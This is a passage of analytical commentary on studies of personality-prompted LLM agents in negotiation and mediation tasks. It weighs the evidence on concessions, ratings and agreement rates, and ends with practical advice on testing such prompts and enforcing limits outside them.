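Han, Kwon and Gratch tested whether the same personality prompt has the same effect in different settings. They prompted agents to show a high or low level of one trait and put them in a casual chat, the jersey dispute, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. The agents' partner had no personality prompt. A judge model then rated the personality each agent displayed. The gap in ratings between high-trait and low-trait agents was widest in the chat and the artworks task, and narrowest in the negotiation and the conversation with the distressed person.

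Judging by the agents' concessions, personality prompts keep more of their effect in a dispute than those ratings alone suggest. Buyers with the agreeable prompt had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund by the end, while those with the disagreeable prompt mostly stayed below 10 per cent. In the artworks task, each agent began with a ranking exactly opposite to its partner's, and adopting the partner's ranking completely would have been a change of 12 points. Agreeable agents moved 6 or 7 points, about halfway, and disagreeable agents moved fewer than 3. The agents' vocabulary hardly depended on the setting, and agreeable agents used a little over twice as many positive emotion words as disagreeable agents in all four.

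So the same prompt can have different effects on an agent's wording, the impression it makes and what it concedes. In a dispute about money, concessions are the most relevant measure. The figures for agreement are much less reliable than those for concessions. Agreeable buyers reached a deal in 20 per cent of negotiations and disagreeable ones in none, but every published rate is a multiple of ten, so each may come from only ten dialogues and the difference could be just two deals.

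Han, Kwon and Gratch regard the variation between settings as sensible adaptation, in line with whole trait theory. They may be right, but showing that an agent has a stable distribution of behaviour would require repeated samples from the same settings. Some of the variation may also come from the judging, since a judge may apply a stricter standard of kindness to a conversation identified as a quarrel.

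*Simulating Dispute Mediation* assigned conflict modes to agents directly instead of giving them personalities. It used 330 real civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. A mediator proposed a solution, the parties argued about it, and a case counted as settled only if every party accepted the result. Parties assigned the competing mode almost never settled disputes over resources, but this shows mainly that the models followed their instructions, because an agent told to put its own interests first and dominate others has more or less been told to reject the mediator's proposal.

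### Does a prompt create a trait?

The personality prompts in disputes are closer to assigned conflict modes than they first appear. In the study by Han, Kwon and Gratch, the prompts described a "high agreeableness" agent as kind, cooperative and trusting, and a "low agreeableness" agent as argumentative, suspicious and hostile. These descriptions give an agent a way of handling a dispute but much less guidance on whether to change its answer to a moral dilemma. This could explain why agreeable prompts affected refunds but not conformity, but it is only a guess because the studies also used different models and tasks.

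If the agent is the deployed system, the prompt is part of it. The system would have a trait in the full sense if agents prompted to be agreeable consistently conceded more than disagreeable ones across many disputes, just as a person who got their stubbornness from their parents is still stubborn.

If the agent is the model, the personality prompt is a strong cue, and the experiments show only that the model follows it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one model concedes in 30 per cent of disputes and another in 60 per cent when neither has a personality prompt. They concede in 80 and 85 per cent when told to be agreeable, and in 10 and 15 per cent when told to be tough. Either prompt hides most of the difference between the models, much as the finance director's threat hid the difference between the research and marketing agents. A study that always assigns a personality therefore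 can't reveal a model's own.

A company needs to know how well a personality prompt holds up against everything else the agent reads. It may not hold up reliably. When the penalties in the prisoner's dilemma were tiny, some agents cooperated more if they were told to be selfish. Kwon and colleagues used a single style of prompt and didn't test whether rewording it would change their results. An experimenter could test how robust such a prompt is by paraphrasing it, using it in disputes that its adjectives don't obviously cover, and having the other side push against it for thirty messages instead of three.

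If the prompt reliably shapes how an agent acts in disputes, a company can treat it as a specification. It should settle on exact wording, test the whole system on its own kinds of dispute, and repeat the tests whenever the prompt or the model changes. Comparing models without the prompt would then be of little use, because the prompt may shrink or reverse the differences between them.

If the prompt is one cue among many, the other side can supply competing ones. A supplier who writes warmly about partnership for twenty messages may gradually undo an instruction to be tough. The company should then enforce its essential limits outside the prompt, for instance by having the harness block any offer below £60,000. Under either view, it shouldn't check whether the prompt worked by asking the agent if it is tough, because the agent's description of itself is the one thing a personality prompt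 reliably changes.
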